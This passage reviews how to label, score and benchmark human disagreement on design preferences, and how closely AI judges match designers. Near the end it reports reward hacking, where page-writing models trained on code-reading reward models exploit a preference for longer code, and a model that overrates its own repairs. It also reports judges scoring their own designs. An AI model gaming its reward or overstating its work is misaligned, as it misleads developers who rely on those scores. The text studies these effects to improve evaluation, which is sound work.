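Bradley–Terry reward models already predict the share of votes for page A from the two pages' scores, s_A and s_B:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Training adjusts the scores to lower the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

where q is the label. For a 3–2 pair, q is 1 under the majority label and 0.6 under the soft label.

| Predicted share for page A | Loss with majority label | Loss with soft label |
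|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

With the majority label, the confident prediction has the lower loss. A prediction of 0.99 would lower the loss further, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at 0.6, and widening the gap between the scores beyond 0.41 would raise it.

A developer can get the same effect by training on each designer's vote separately, as Zhu and colleagues did with *TASTE*. The losses on three votes for A and two for B add up to exactly five times the soft-label loss, so the separate votes contain no extra information about the pair. Zhu and colleagues write, however, that this method gives about five times as much independent training signal as soft labels. They also gave more weight to pairs on which designers agreed. This doesn't change the best prediction for any single pair, but a model that can't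 fit every pair will fit the unanimous ones more closely.

In their first round of experiments, accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of 58.3% whether they used majority or soft labels. Accuracy depends only on which page gets the higher score, so the experiments don't show whether soft labels improved the predicted shares.

### Scoring a probability

Cross-entropy can also serve as a test score. A common alternative is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a vote for A and each actual vote, counted as 1 for A and 0 for B. On the 3–2 pair, a prediction of 0.9 scores 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33, and a prediction of 0.6 scores 0.24.

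The Brier score and cross-entropy are both proper scoring rules, so a model gets its best expected score by predicting the true share of votes. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If a model gives page A a probability of 0.999 and a designer votes for page B, that vote adds almost 1 to the Brier total but 6.9 to the cross-entropy total. A few careless clicks can therefore dominate a cross-entropy score.

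When raters disagree, even a perfect model that doesn't know who is voting can't expect an average Brier score below half the rate at which two raters disagree. This minimum is 0.188 for *DesignPref* and 0.212 for *TASTE*, while a model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25. A score of 0.23 on *TASTE* is only 0.02 better than always predicting 0.5, but that is about half the improvement possible.

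A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the shares of votes that pages receive. For example, across all the pairs where it predicts 70% for one page, those pages should get 70% of the votes. This check works even with one vote per pair, so an arena could run it on its existing data. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated when the pages appear in random order. Proper scoring rules reward both calibration and the ability to tell clear pairs from close ones.

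A developer can often correct an overconfident reward model easily by dividing every score gap by the same constant, chosen using separate data. For example, dividing by 5.4 reduces a gap of 2.2 (a 90% prediction) to 0.41 (60%). The predicted winners stay the same, so anyone who tracks only accuracy won't notice the overconfidence or its correction.

### Spreads on a rating scale

Ratings from 1 to 5 need a score that takes the order of the answers into account. If every designer gives a page a 4, a model that predicts all 5s is closer than one that predicts all 1s, but a measure that treats the ratings as plain categories gives both the same error. The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, counts how far the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. It is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second. In general,

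distance = Σ |predicted share at or below k − actual share at or below k|

summed over the points k of the scale. The distance also reveals differences that a mean hides. A page that gets half 1s and half 5s has the same mean as a page that gets only 3s, but their distributions are a distance of 2 apart.

In 2017, Hossein Talebi and Peyman Milanfar of Google used a version of this distance to train NIMA, a model that predicts the distribution of viewers' 1-to-10 ratings of a photograph. Their main dataset, AVA, held about 255,000 photographs with roughly 200 ratings each, enough to estimate each distribution well. In *AUV-Bench*, three designers rated each page, so the share giving any particular score can only be zero, a third, two thirds or one.

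### Results from language and image data

Most experiments with soft labels have used text or ordinary photographs. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) compared training methods on six datasets, for tasks ranging from tagging parts of speech to classifying images. Even simple-looking tasks produced disagreement. For one photograph, the official label was "street", but every annotator chose "inside city".

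Training directly on soft labels worked best when a dataset was large and had many judgments per item from good annotators. On such datasets, it beat training on majority labels and even on official expert labels, in both accuracy and match with the annotators' spread. On the other datasets, combining official and soft labels usually gave the best accuracy. Design datasets with three to five raters per item seem closer to this second group, except that they have no official answer to combine with the votes. Uma and colleagues also mention a 2015 comparison by Emily Jamison and Iryna Gurevych in which soft labels had no advantage in accuracy.

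The ranking of training methods depended heavily on how Uma and colleagues scored them, and researchers still disagree about the right score. The Learning With Disagreements shared tasks, in which teams compete on common data, used cross-entropy in 2021 and 2023. For the third edition, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025) replaced it with the earth mover's distance for rating scales and the Manhattan distance for categories, citing earlier work showing that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between predicted and observed shares, so a 60–40 prediction for an 80–20 vote is off by 0.4.

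The Manhattan distance is easier to read, since a perfect match scores zero, but it is risky with small panels. Suppose 90% of designers prefer page A. A panel of five will be unanimous for A 59% of the time, so a model gets its lowest average distance by predicting 100%, not 90%. With one vote per pair, the model would do best by always predicting 100% for the more popular page. The Brier score doesn't have this flaw, so it seems the safer choice for design panels of three to five people.

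### Predicting people and pooling the predictions

The 2025 shared task also asked teams to predict each annotator's answer. Adding up these predictions gives a soft label. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed a language model examples of each annotator's past answers, and they report that the resulting soft labels were competitive with other methods.

*Jury Learning* (2022) develops the same idea into a way of choosing whose opinions count. Its demonstration used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people out of a pool of 17,280. The method has three steps:

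1. A model learns to predict how each person would rate a new comment, from the text, the person's past ratings and the groups they belong to.
2. A developer specifies a jury of twelve, for example by gender, race and political affiliation.
3. The software draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings in each and reports the median jury's result.

The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction. When the model used annotators' group membership but not their individual identities, the error was 0.81, so most of the improvement came from identifying the individual annotator. For the average rating of ten known annotators, the error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard model. When 16 online moderators designed their own juries, an average of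 13.6% of the toxic-or-not decisions changed. Annotators disagreed more about the comments whose label changed (46.4% of the time) than about the rest (37.2%).

Modeling individual raters may help less with design preferences, because part of the improvement probably came from learning how strict each person is, which doesn't affect pairwise comparisons. In *DesignPref*, models fitted to one designer beat the pooled model by only 2.7 points. For design, the ability to choose a jury may be more useful. A developer could ask for six older customers and six designers, and anyone who disagreed with the result could see whose opinions produced it. The data would have to include enough people from both groups and record each rater's relevant characteristics.

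Distributional reward models give each page a range of possible scores instead of a single one. Suppose people's scores for a safe page and a divisive page both average 1, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the safe page and 2 for the divisive one. If the scores are normally distributed and independent, each page beats the other half the time. But against a weak page with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the safe page wins 92% of votes and the divisive page only 69%. Bradley–Terry can't represent this, because two pages that split their votes evenly must have the same strength, and so the same chance against any third page. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed a distributional model for chatbots in 2023 and found that it made them less vulnerable to prompts designed to get around their safety training.

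### When a rater would accept either page

A vote share also doesn't show whether designers would accept the page they didn't choose. Suppose 60% of designers choose page A over page B in a forced choice. It may be that 60% would accept only A and 40% only B, in which case whichever page a bakery uses will disappoint many people. Or it may be that 20% would accept only A, while the other 80% would accept either page and choose at random, which also gives A 60%. Every designer then accepts A and 80% accept B, so the bakery could safely use either page.

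Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). They prove that forced-choice data can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions give every combination of acceptable answers its own option. For pairwise comparisons, they recommend a clearly defined tie option. Otherwise, raters can mark every answer they find reasonable, and a model can be scored on how well it predicts the share of raters who accept each one.

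Guerdan and colleagues tested eight language models as raters on 11 tasks, such as judging whether a text is toxic or fluent. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the models were scored on agreement with forced-choice labels. When they were scored against the answers people would accept, Mistral Small ranked first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched human decisions 30% less well. But the researchers had no data on which answers the human raters would have accepted, so they simulated it by varying how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. The experiments therefore show how badly forced-choice labels can mislead, but they don't measure how often this happens.

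In these simulations, the best soft-label measure based on forced-choice shares picked nearly as good a model as the full method until about 20% to 30% of the people who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. For existing data, collecting both kinds of answer on 100 more items recovered most of what forced choice had lost. A design benchmark could do this cheaply by taking a small sample of comparisons and asking raters after each choice whether they would also accept the other page.

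### How accurate can a model be on *TASTE*?

Many benchmarks will continue to report accuracy against majority labels, so readers need to know the highest accuracy a model could reach. Zhu and colleagues calculate two ceilings from the shares of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes in *TASTE*. The first is for a single designer:

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 0.741

The second is for an oracle that always picks the majority's choice on 5–0 and 4–1 pairs and guesses on 3–2 pairs:

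0.173 + 0.361 + 0.466 × 0.5 = 0.767

Zhu and colleagues describe the first figure as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but their formula uses the majority of all five, so each designer's vote helps decide the answer it is scored against. When the designers split 3–2 on a pair, each of the three in the majority counts as correct only because their own vote broke a 2–2 tie among the other four.

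Leaving out the designer's own vote changes the result for 3–2 pairs. Each of the three majority voters now faces a 2–2 tie, which we can score as half correct. Each of the two minority voters faces a 3–1 majority for the other image and is wrong. The average is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 0.3, and the single-designer figure becomes

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.60

If the ties are dropped instead, it is 0.64. Either way, it is far below 0.741.

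A reward model is like a sixth designer whose vote doesn't count toward the panel's majority. The beta distribution that reproduces the *TASTE* vote counts also gives an estimate of how often a sixth designer would match that majority.

| Vote | Designer's own vote counted | Own vote left out | Sixth designer (estimate) | Best trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 100% | 74% | 65.3% |
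| 4–1 | 80% | 80% | 64% | 60.0% |
| 3–2 | 60% | 30% | 55% | 60.2% |
| All pairs | 74.1% | 60% | 61% | 61.1% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that their scorer is still 13 points short of a single designer, but by the fairer comparison it matches the panel about as often as another designer would. Oddly, it does better than a designer on the pairs that divide designers and worse on the clearest ones, though some of that pattern may be chance.

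A model can outperform a single designer because it can learn the average opinion of many. One that always knew which image most designers prefer would match the five-person majority on about 76% of pairs. The oracle's 76.7% is close to this partly because two errors happen to offset each other. Its accuracy is too high on 4–1 pairs, where the panel sometimes goes against most designers, and too low on 3–2 pairs, where knowing the general preference is better than guessing. Zhu and colleagues' advice to suspect an error when accuracy on this data exceeds 78% still seems sound.

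### How far off is a vote share?

The estimates for a sixth designer are also better soft labels than the raw vote shares. A 5–0 vote gives a raw label of 100%, but another designer would probably agree only 74% of the time. Adding about 2.8 imaginary votes to each side before dividing gives the adjusted label, so 5–0 becomes 7.8 / 10.6, or about 74%. The right number of imaginary votes varies by dataset and is smaller where designers agree more.

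Raw shares are not a bad basis for training when there are many pairs, because their errors average out as long as the model doesn't memorize individual labels. They are a poor description of any one pair. The standard error of a share is

√[q(1 − q) / K]

for K raters. If 60% of all designers prefer page A, that is 22 percentage points with five raters and 11 with twenty. Getting the share to within ten points, with 95% confidence, takes about 92 raters.

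### More raters or more pairs?

With a fixed budget, each extra vote on one pair means one fewer on another. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted their simulator to real ratings of subjective material, then simulated answers from people and two models. The first model drew its answers from the same distribution as the people, and the second had noise mixed in. They looked for the smallest number of human ratings that could reliably show the first model to be better.

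The table lists that budget for two measures, along with the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result. Total variation is the simulator's name for the Manhattan distance.

| Data | Majority accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Offensive content, 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
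| Chatbot safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend using more items to measure accuracy against the majority and more raters, often more than ten per item, to measure the range of opinion.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the right-hand column. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 per item covers only about eight comments, and a benchmark with eight pairs of pages could hardly represent bakeries, login screens and games. For the same budgets, the confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with five to seven raters per item. The simulated models also gave as many answers per item as the people did, so part of the benefit of more ratings per item came from measuring the models better. A reward model outputs a probability directly, so it doesn't need this sampling. Pandita and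 colleagues acknowledge that their simulator doesn't cover models with soft labels and that they haven't tested its recommendations on newly collected data.

Other studies differ on whether to collect more ratings per item or to rate more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

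The form of the score explains much of this conflict. Accuracy against individual votes, the Brier score and cross-entropy are all averages over single votes. For such averages, a second vote on the same pair adds less than a vote on a new pair, because it partly repeats the first. N pairs with K votes each are worth about

NK / [1 + (K − 1)α]

independent votes, where α is the chance-corrected agreement. The table applies this to 5,000 votes with an alpha of 0.15, as in *TASTE*.

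| How the votes are spread | Margin of error for a model's match with votes | Standard error of one pair's share |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 pairs, 1 rater each | 1.4 points | 50 points |
| 1,000 pairs, 5 raters each | 1.8 points | 22 points |
| 250 pairs, 20 raters each | 2.7 points | 11 points |

Measuring how far a model's prediction is from the observed share is different, because errors in the share count against the model. If 60% of designers prefer page A, the share in a panel of five will be off by 17 points on average, and even a perfect model will appear wrong by that much. Such measures therefore need many raters per pair, an expense that a benchmark can avoid by using the Brier score.

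Calculating agreement or an accuracy ceiling requires several raters for at least some pairs. With 5,000 votes, a benchmark could have 20 designers judge each of 100 pairs and use the other 3,000 votes on new pairs. Making new pairs also takes work, and a designer has to read each new request, which somewhat favors having more raters per pair.

The formula assumes that different people supply the votes. If five designers judge all 5,000 pairs, the results will describe those five precisely, but adding pairs won't make the five designers more typical of designers in general. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds this effect to the simulations by tracking how each rater behaves across items. The best number of raters per item then rose from 9 to 20 for toxic comments and from 40 to 100 for chatbot safety.

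### Taste mixed with carelessness

One objection to soft labels is that they preserve random noise along with real disagreement. If a fifth of all votes are random clicks, a true 90–10 split becomes 82–18 and a true 60–40 split becomes 58–42. A reward model trained on those shares will predict votes correctly but underestimate how strongly attentive raters agree.

Majority labels don't solve this problem. With the same random clicks, a panel of five picks the more popular page in a 60–40 pair 65% of the time instead of 68%, and the label records the result as certain. Soft labels can at least be corrected if the rate of random clicks is known. In this example, subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8 turns 82% back into 90%. Repeat judgments can be used to estimate the rate. If a fifth of votes were random and attentive designers never changed their minds, 82% of votes would be the same the second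 time. Real designers do sometimes change their minds, so this method would overestimate the rate. It also assumes that random clicks are equally common on every pair, although tired raters may click at random more often when two pages are hard to tell apart.

Whether to correct the shares depends on what the model is for. The uncorrected shares are right for predicting the next batch of votes collected in the same way, because that batch will contain careless votes too. But they would mislead a bakery that wants to know how many customers would prefer a darker page.

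One dataset in the 2025 shared task, described by Leonardelli and colleagues, includes a direct check for mistakes. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, and explained each label. They then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid. The shared task used only the first-round labels, so its soft labels still include answers that the annotators might later have rejected.

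Designers could do the same with their reasons for choosing a page. A designer who voted against a page because it had no order button might withdraw the vote after learning that the button was further down, while one who disliked the dark background would have nothing to correct. It would be safer to have designers review their own reasons before they see anyone else's, so their judgments stay independent.

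## How close do AI judges come to human judgments of design?

The best AI judges (general models prompted to evaluate designs) match a panel's scores for how web pages look about as well as another designer would. AI judges fall further short of people when the score also depends on whether a website works. The table compares published results with the best available human figure for the same kind of label.

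| Labels | AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mean scores of three designers (Deng and colleagues) | Correlation of 0.50–0.57 | About 0.48 for one more designer (estimate) |
| Majority of five designers (Zhu and colleagues) | 50–54% for ready-made systems, 61% for one trained on designers' votes | About 61% for a sixth designer (estimate) |
| Individual designers' choices (Peng and colleagues) | 55% for UIClip, 57.5% after training on the panel's votes | 62% for another designer |
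| Experts using rubrics (Li and colleagues) | 70% | 85% |
| Single arena votes (Chi and colleagues) | 69% for a prompted judge, 70–71% for a trained reward model | 77% for experts, on older votes |
| Single designers' votes (Huang and colleagues) | 77% | Not reported |

The percentages in different rows are not comparable, because some datasets contain much closer pairs than others. A score of 61% on one dataset can be as good as 77% on another.

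### Scoring one page at a time

In *AUV-Bench*, seven leading models scored screenshots on the same eight aspects as the designers. The models' scores correlated at 0.50 to 0.57 with the designers' mean scores. Those means have a reliability of 0.637, so even a model that perfectly predicted the average opinion of designers in general would correlate with them at only about √0.637, or 0.80. A single designer's scores have a reliability of 0.368, so another designer's scores would correlate with the means at about √(0.368 × 0.637), or 0.48.

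The leading models are therefore slightly ahead of a single designer. They have the advantage of applying the same standard to every page, while the human scores come from designers who differ in strictness. A correlation of 0.57 means that the model and the panel agree on the order of a random pair of pages about 69% of the time. The figure would be 66% for the extra designer and 80% at the ceiling. Smaller open models did worse, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.45.

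AI scores can rank pages reasonably well and still be too high. Deng and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to score generated pages, and on the pages that designers also scored, its scores averaged 0.81 points higher than theirs. A correction fitted to the designers' scores removed this bias and cut the average error from 0.95 to 0.61 points. It also lowered the correlation with the designers' scores from 0.57 to 0.51, largely because it gave some pages the same score when their original scores had differed. The uncorrected scores therefore suit a developer who only needs to know which page is better.

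More worryingly, two models usually gave a page with a planted flaw, such as uneven spacing or text with too little contrast, the same overall score as the original. Qwen3.7-Plus did so in 83.5% of cases and Qwen3.8-Max in 86.4%. But when shown both versions together, Qwen3.8-Max picked out the flawed one 79.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 5, the best model, did so 91.1% of the time. The models could often detect the difference, but it was too small to change a score on a 1-to-5 scale. Designers didn't score the flawed versions, and they might also have left many of their scores unchanged, since each flaw affected only a few elements.

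The models were much worse at naming the flaw than at noticing it. Claude Opus 5 identified the flawed page, the affected aspects and the exact regions in only 24.7% of cases, and no other model did better. A judge's written reasons may therefore be wrong even when it chooses the right page.

### Why ranking models is easier than judging pairs

*FigmaEval* has the highest agreement with designers' votes in the table. Eleven models each designed 84 apps of about nine screens. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then each scored every design three times on 22 criteria, for a maximum of 53 points. The design with the higher average across these nine totals was also the professional designer's choice in 76.6% of comparisons. The designers didn't know which model had made which design.

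Huang and colleagues' ranking of the eleven models by score had a tau of 0.76 with the designers' ranking. Judging from the published results, the two rankings put 48 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order and six in opposite order, and the designers tied the remaining pair, so tau is (48 − 6) / 55.

Ranking models is an easier test than comparing two designs, because errors on individual designs partly cancel out. Suppose designers prefer model X's work to model Y's on 70% of tasks, and AI judges get a random 23.4% of pairs wrong. The AI judges will then prefer X on about 61% of tasks. Over 84 tasks, X will come out ahead about 97% of the time. So a tau of 0.76 doesn't mean the scores are reliable enough for choosing between two drafts of one app.

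All six reversals involve five models in the middle of the ranking, whose win rates with designers ranged only from 46.8% to 49.5%. The published percentages are consistent with about 216 comparisons per model, which would put the margin of error on each win rate at nearly seven points. The designers' order of these five could easily change in a repeat, so the reversals are weak evidence against the AI judges. The agreement on the other pairs is also less impressive than it looks, because a wide spread in win rates makes models easier to rank, and designers chose the top model's work 78% of the time and the bottom model's 14%.

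The wide range of quality also makes the 76.6% easier to reach. A rule that always picked the work of the higher-rated model would match roughly 69% of the designers' votes if every pair of models were compared equally often, though ties would lower that figure somewhat. When the AI judges gave each design one holistic score, they matched 65.6% of votes, little or no better than this rule. They matched 71.2% when they scored six broad aspects and 76.6% when they used the full list of criteria.

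Huang and colleagues don't report how often two designers agreed, but a predictor matching 76.6% of individual votes implies that two designers would agree on at least about 64% of pairs, if ties were rare. The true figure could be much higher, so it is unclear how far the AI judges are from the best accuracy possible given how much designers disagree.

Two features of the test may have helped the AI judges. The researchers based the criteria partly on faults that designers had found in AI-made Figma files, so they may suit this benchmark better than others. The judges Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also scored their own designs. Designers ranked Opus first too, so favoritism can't be the only reason for its high score, but the test would be fairer if it excluded each judge's scores for its own designs.

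### Judging websites that have to work

Human experts lead AI judges most clearly in *WebDevJudge*, a 2025 paper. Its best AI judge, GPT-4.1, matched 70.3% of the labels, while the experts matched 84.6%, with ties counted in both figures. The models tested in the paper are now well behind the best, so the 14-point gap describes AI judges in 2025.

AI judges that compared two pages together beat those that scored each page separately by more than eight points on average. Detailed criteria made little difference in comparisons, but when judges scored pages separately, yes-or-no rubrics worked much better than five-point scales. This fits *FigmaEval*, where AI judges also scored designs separately and more detailed criteria helped. A judge scoring a page on its own has no second page to measure it against, so its reference point has to come from the criteria.

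Li and colleagues looked for the source of the errors with 502 small checks, each testing whether a page could perform a particular task. GPT-4.1, which read only the code, recognized 90% of the tasks that worked, but only 72% of the tasks it approved actually worked. Code for an order button can look correct even if the button does nothing. UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that operated the pages, did better on this measure, with 82% of the tasks it approved actually working. But it recognized only 70% of the working tasks, because it sometimes failed to operate a page that worked. Each judge was correct on 75.1% of the checks.

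The figures for arena votes are more recent. A small Qwen model that Chi and colleagues trained as a reward model on 20,160 earlier votes did slightly better than Gemini 3 Flash, which reached 69.1% with interaction traces. (The paper gives its accuracy as 70.2% in one place and 70.8% in another.)

Each pair in this dataset has only one vote, so we can't tell how often people would agree with each other on these pairs. The closest available figure is from experts, who matched the original WebDev Arena votes 77% of the time, excluding ties. If outside experts would match the newer votes equally often, the AI systems are about six to eight percentage points behind them.

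### Position bias

Asking an AI judge to compare the same two designs again with their positions swapped shows whether it favors a position. If it picks the design on the left both times, it chose based on position.

Zhu and colleagues ran this check on six open vision-language models with the graphic designs in *TASTE*. Depending on the model, the verdict followed position on 44% to 87% of pairs. They counted each such pair as half correct, a common rule. For the smallest Qwen model, 77.5% of verdicts followed position, and the other 22.5% matched the designers' majority 63% of the time. Its accuracy was therefore

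0.225 × 0.63 + 0.775 × 0.5 ≈ 0.53

The largest Qwen model chose by position on only 46% of pairs, but just 57% of its other verdicts were right, so its accuracy was almost the same. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and perception. A simpler explanation is that a strongly biased model departs from its usual position only when the two designs differ greatly, and those pairs are easier to judge.

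Judging each pair twice, with the order of the designs swapped, stops position from favoring one design and identifies the pairs on which the verdict is unreliable. It doesn't make the judge more accurate, because a verdict that changes with the order gets half credit, so the judge's score is the average of its accuracy in the two orders.

The bias was weaker in *WebDevJudge*, where three models gave the same verdict in both orders on 83% to 90% of pairs, and it didn't always favor the same position. When judging without criteria, GPT-4.1 favored the second page on 15.8% of pairs and the first on 0.9%, while DeepSeek-V3 more often favored the first. Reversing the order changed overall agreement with the labels by at most 1.5 points, because the errors largely canceled out. If a benchmark always put the same contestant second, the errors would not cancel, and with GPT-4.1 as judge that contestant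 would win about 57% of comparisons against an equally good rival.

Telling the AI judges to ignore the order didn't remove the bias, and their verdicts changed no more often on pairs that humans had called ties. Scoring each design separately avoids the problem but loses the advantage of direct comparison.

### The right kind of training votes

Three scorers trained on people's judgments of images did no better on *TASTE* than the prompted models. The best of them, HPSv2.1, was trained on more than 640,000 comparisons of AI-generated images and agreed with the majority of designers 54.3% of the time. A scorer that is given only the image, not the request, agreed with the majority 41.1% of the time on whether the requested text was correct, which is worse than guessing.

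The small scorer trained on designers' votes reached 61.1%, although the whole dataset contains only 21,600 votes. Votes about the right kind of design evidently helped far more than a large number of votes about photographs and illustrations. Part of the gain might come from learning to recognize the four image generators, since they produced all the training and test images. Testing the scorer on images from a fifth generator would show how much. The ready-made judges were fairly small open models, so their results don't show how well the best current models would do.

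### Simulating an audience

Some design teams ask a language model to predict what their users would choose. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) tested this with 29 real preference studies covering 78 choices and 2,073 participants. The models received the same designs and questions as the participants, along with a description of the audience, and generated answers for a simulated group of the same size.

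GPT-4.1's simulated group picked the same favorite as the real group in 53% of the choices, and GPT-5.2's did in 65%. Guessing would score below 50%, because some choices had more than two options. The simulated votes were also usually spread more evenly than the real ones, so a design team could mistake a clear favorite for a close contest. Changing the sampling settings or the detail of the audience description made little difference.

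Kuric and colleagues call this a systematic failure, which seems too strong for a method that picked the audience's favorite 65% of the time with GPT-5.2, the newer model. A second group of people would also sometimes choose a different favorite, particularly in close votes, and the 65% needs to be compared with how often two human groups agree, which is unknown. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which supplied the data and sells tests with real users. Still, a team that relied on GPT-5.2 would have missed its audience's favorite in about a third of these cases.

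### Training a generator on a judge's scores

Errors that cancel out in a ranking can build up when a developer uses a judge to improve a page-writing model. If the model writes 32 drafts of the bakery page and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 2.1 standard deviations above average. If scores correlate at 0.7 with designers' general opinion, the page's quality will be about 1.4 standard deviations above average, which is better than most drafts but not as good as the score suggests.

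Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts a model toward outputs that the judge scores higher. This may lead to pages unlike any on which people have checked the judge, where its scores no longer correlate with human ratings. It also has little effect on flaws that the judge ignores. If a page with uneven spacing gets the same score as a well-spaced one, training on that score does not favor even spacing.

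Chi and colleagues observed part of this problem in an experiment. They trained copies of a small Qwen model to write websites, using one of two reward models. One reward model saw only the code, and the other saw only a recording of the site in use. Each trained copy scored higher on its own reward model, as expected, so those scores can't show which copy really improved more. Two neutral measures favored the recordings:

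| Reward based on | Sites that built successfully | Amount of code |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 81.3% | Baseline |
| Recordings of use | 88.5% | 35.7% less |

Reward models that read code tend to favor longer programs, and training evidently exploited that preference. Longer code does not in itself benefit visitors who never see it. The difference in failed builds appeared even though both rewards included penalties for failure.

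The copy trained on recordings also won 56.7% of its comparisons against the original model, counting only sites that worked. But the winners were chosen by another AI judge, which Chi and colleagues had calibrated to Arena's data. That calibration makes the gain plausible, but the judge could share some of the reward model's biases. People would have to compare the pages to confirm the improvement.

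In a related experiment, GPT 5.6 Luna tried to fix broken features in games and checked its own work over five rounds. A stronger model judged 75.5% of the features fixed when Luna had tested the games by playing them, and 55.4% when Luna had only read the code. Luna also overrated its repairs by more, relative to the stronger model's verdict, when it had only read the code.

In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu and colleagues had 21 designers respond to generated pages by ranking two pages, writing comments, sketching on a screenshot or revising the design directly. The team turned about 1,500 responses into pairs of a better and a worse page, then trained page-writing models to favor code resembling the better one. Human judges preferred pages from models trained on sketches and revisions to those from models trained on rankings. The best model also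 beat GPT-5.

The advantage of revisions makes sense because the two pages in a pair differ mainly in what the designer chose to fix. A ranking of two separately generated pages doesn't show whether the designer cared about the type, the colors or the layout. The team used UIClip only to remove the weakest drafts, which is a safer use because it matched individual designers only about 55% of the time.

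Huang and colleagues also used human comparisons to test a trained generator. They planted 20 kinds of flaws in app screens, had Claude Opus 5 repair them, and trained a small Qwen model on 1,485 records of those repairs. On new tasks, designers preferred the trained model's work to the original model's in 90 of 100 comparisons, with eight ties. Neither this model nor those trained on designers' feedback learned by maximizing an AI judge's score, so their results don't show that such training is safe. Designers could test that by comparing pages from several stages of a training run. If the judge's score kept rising after designers had stopped preferring the newer pages, the extra training would be fitting the model to the judge's preferences rather than the designers'.
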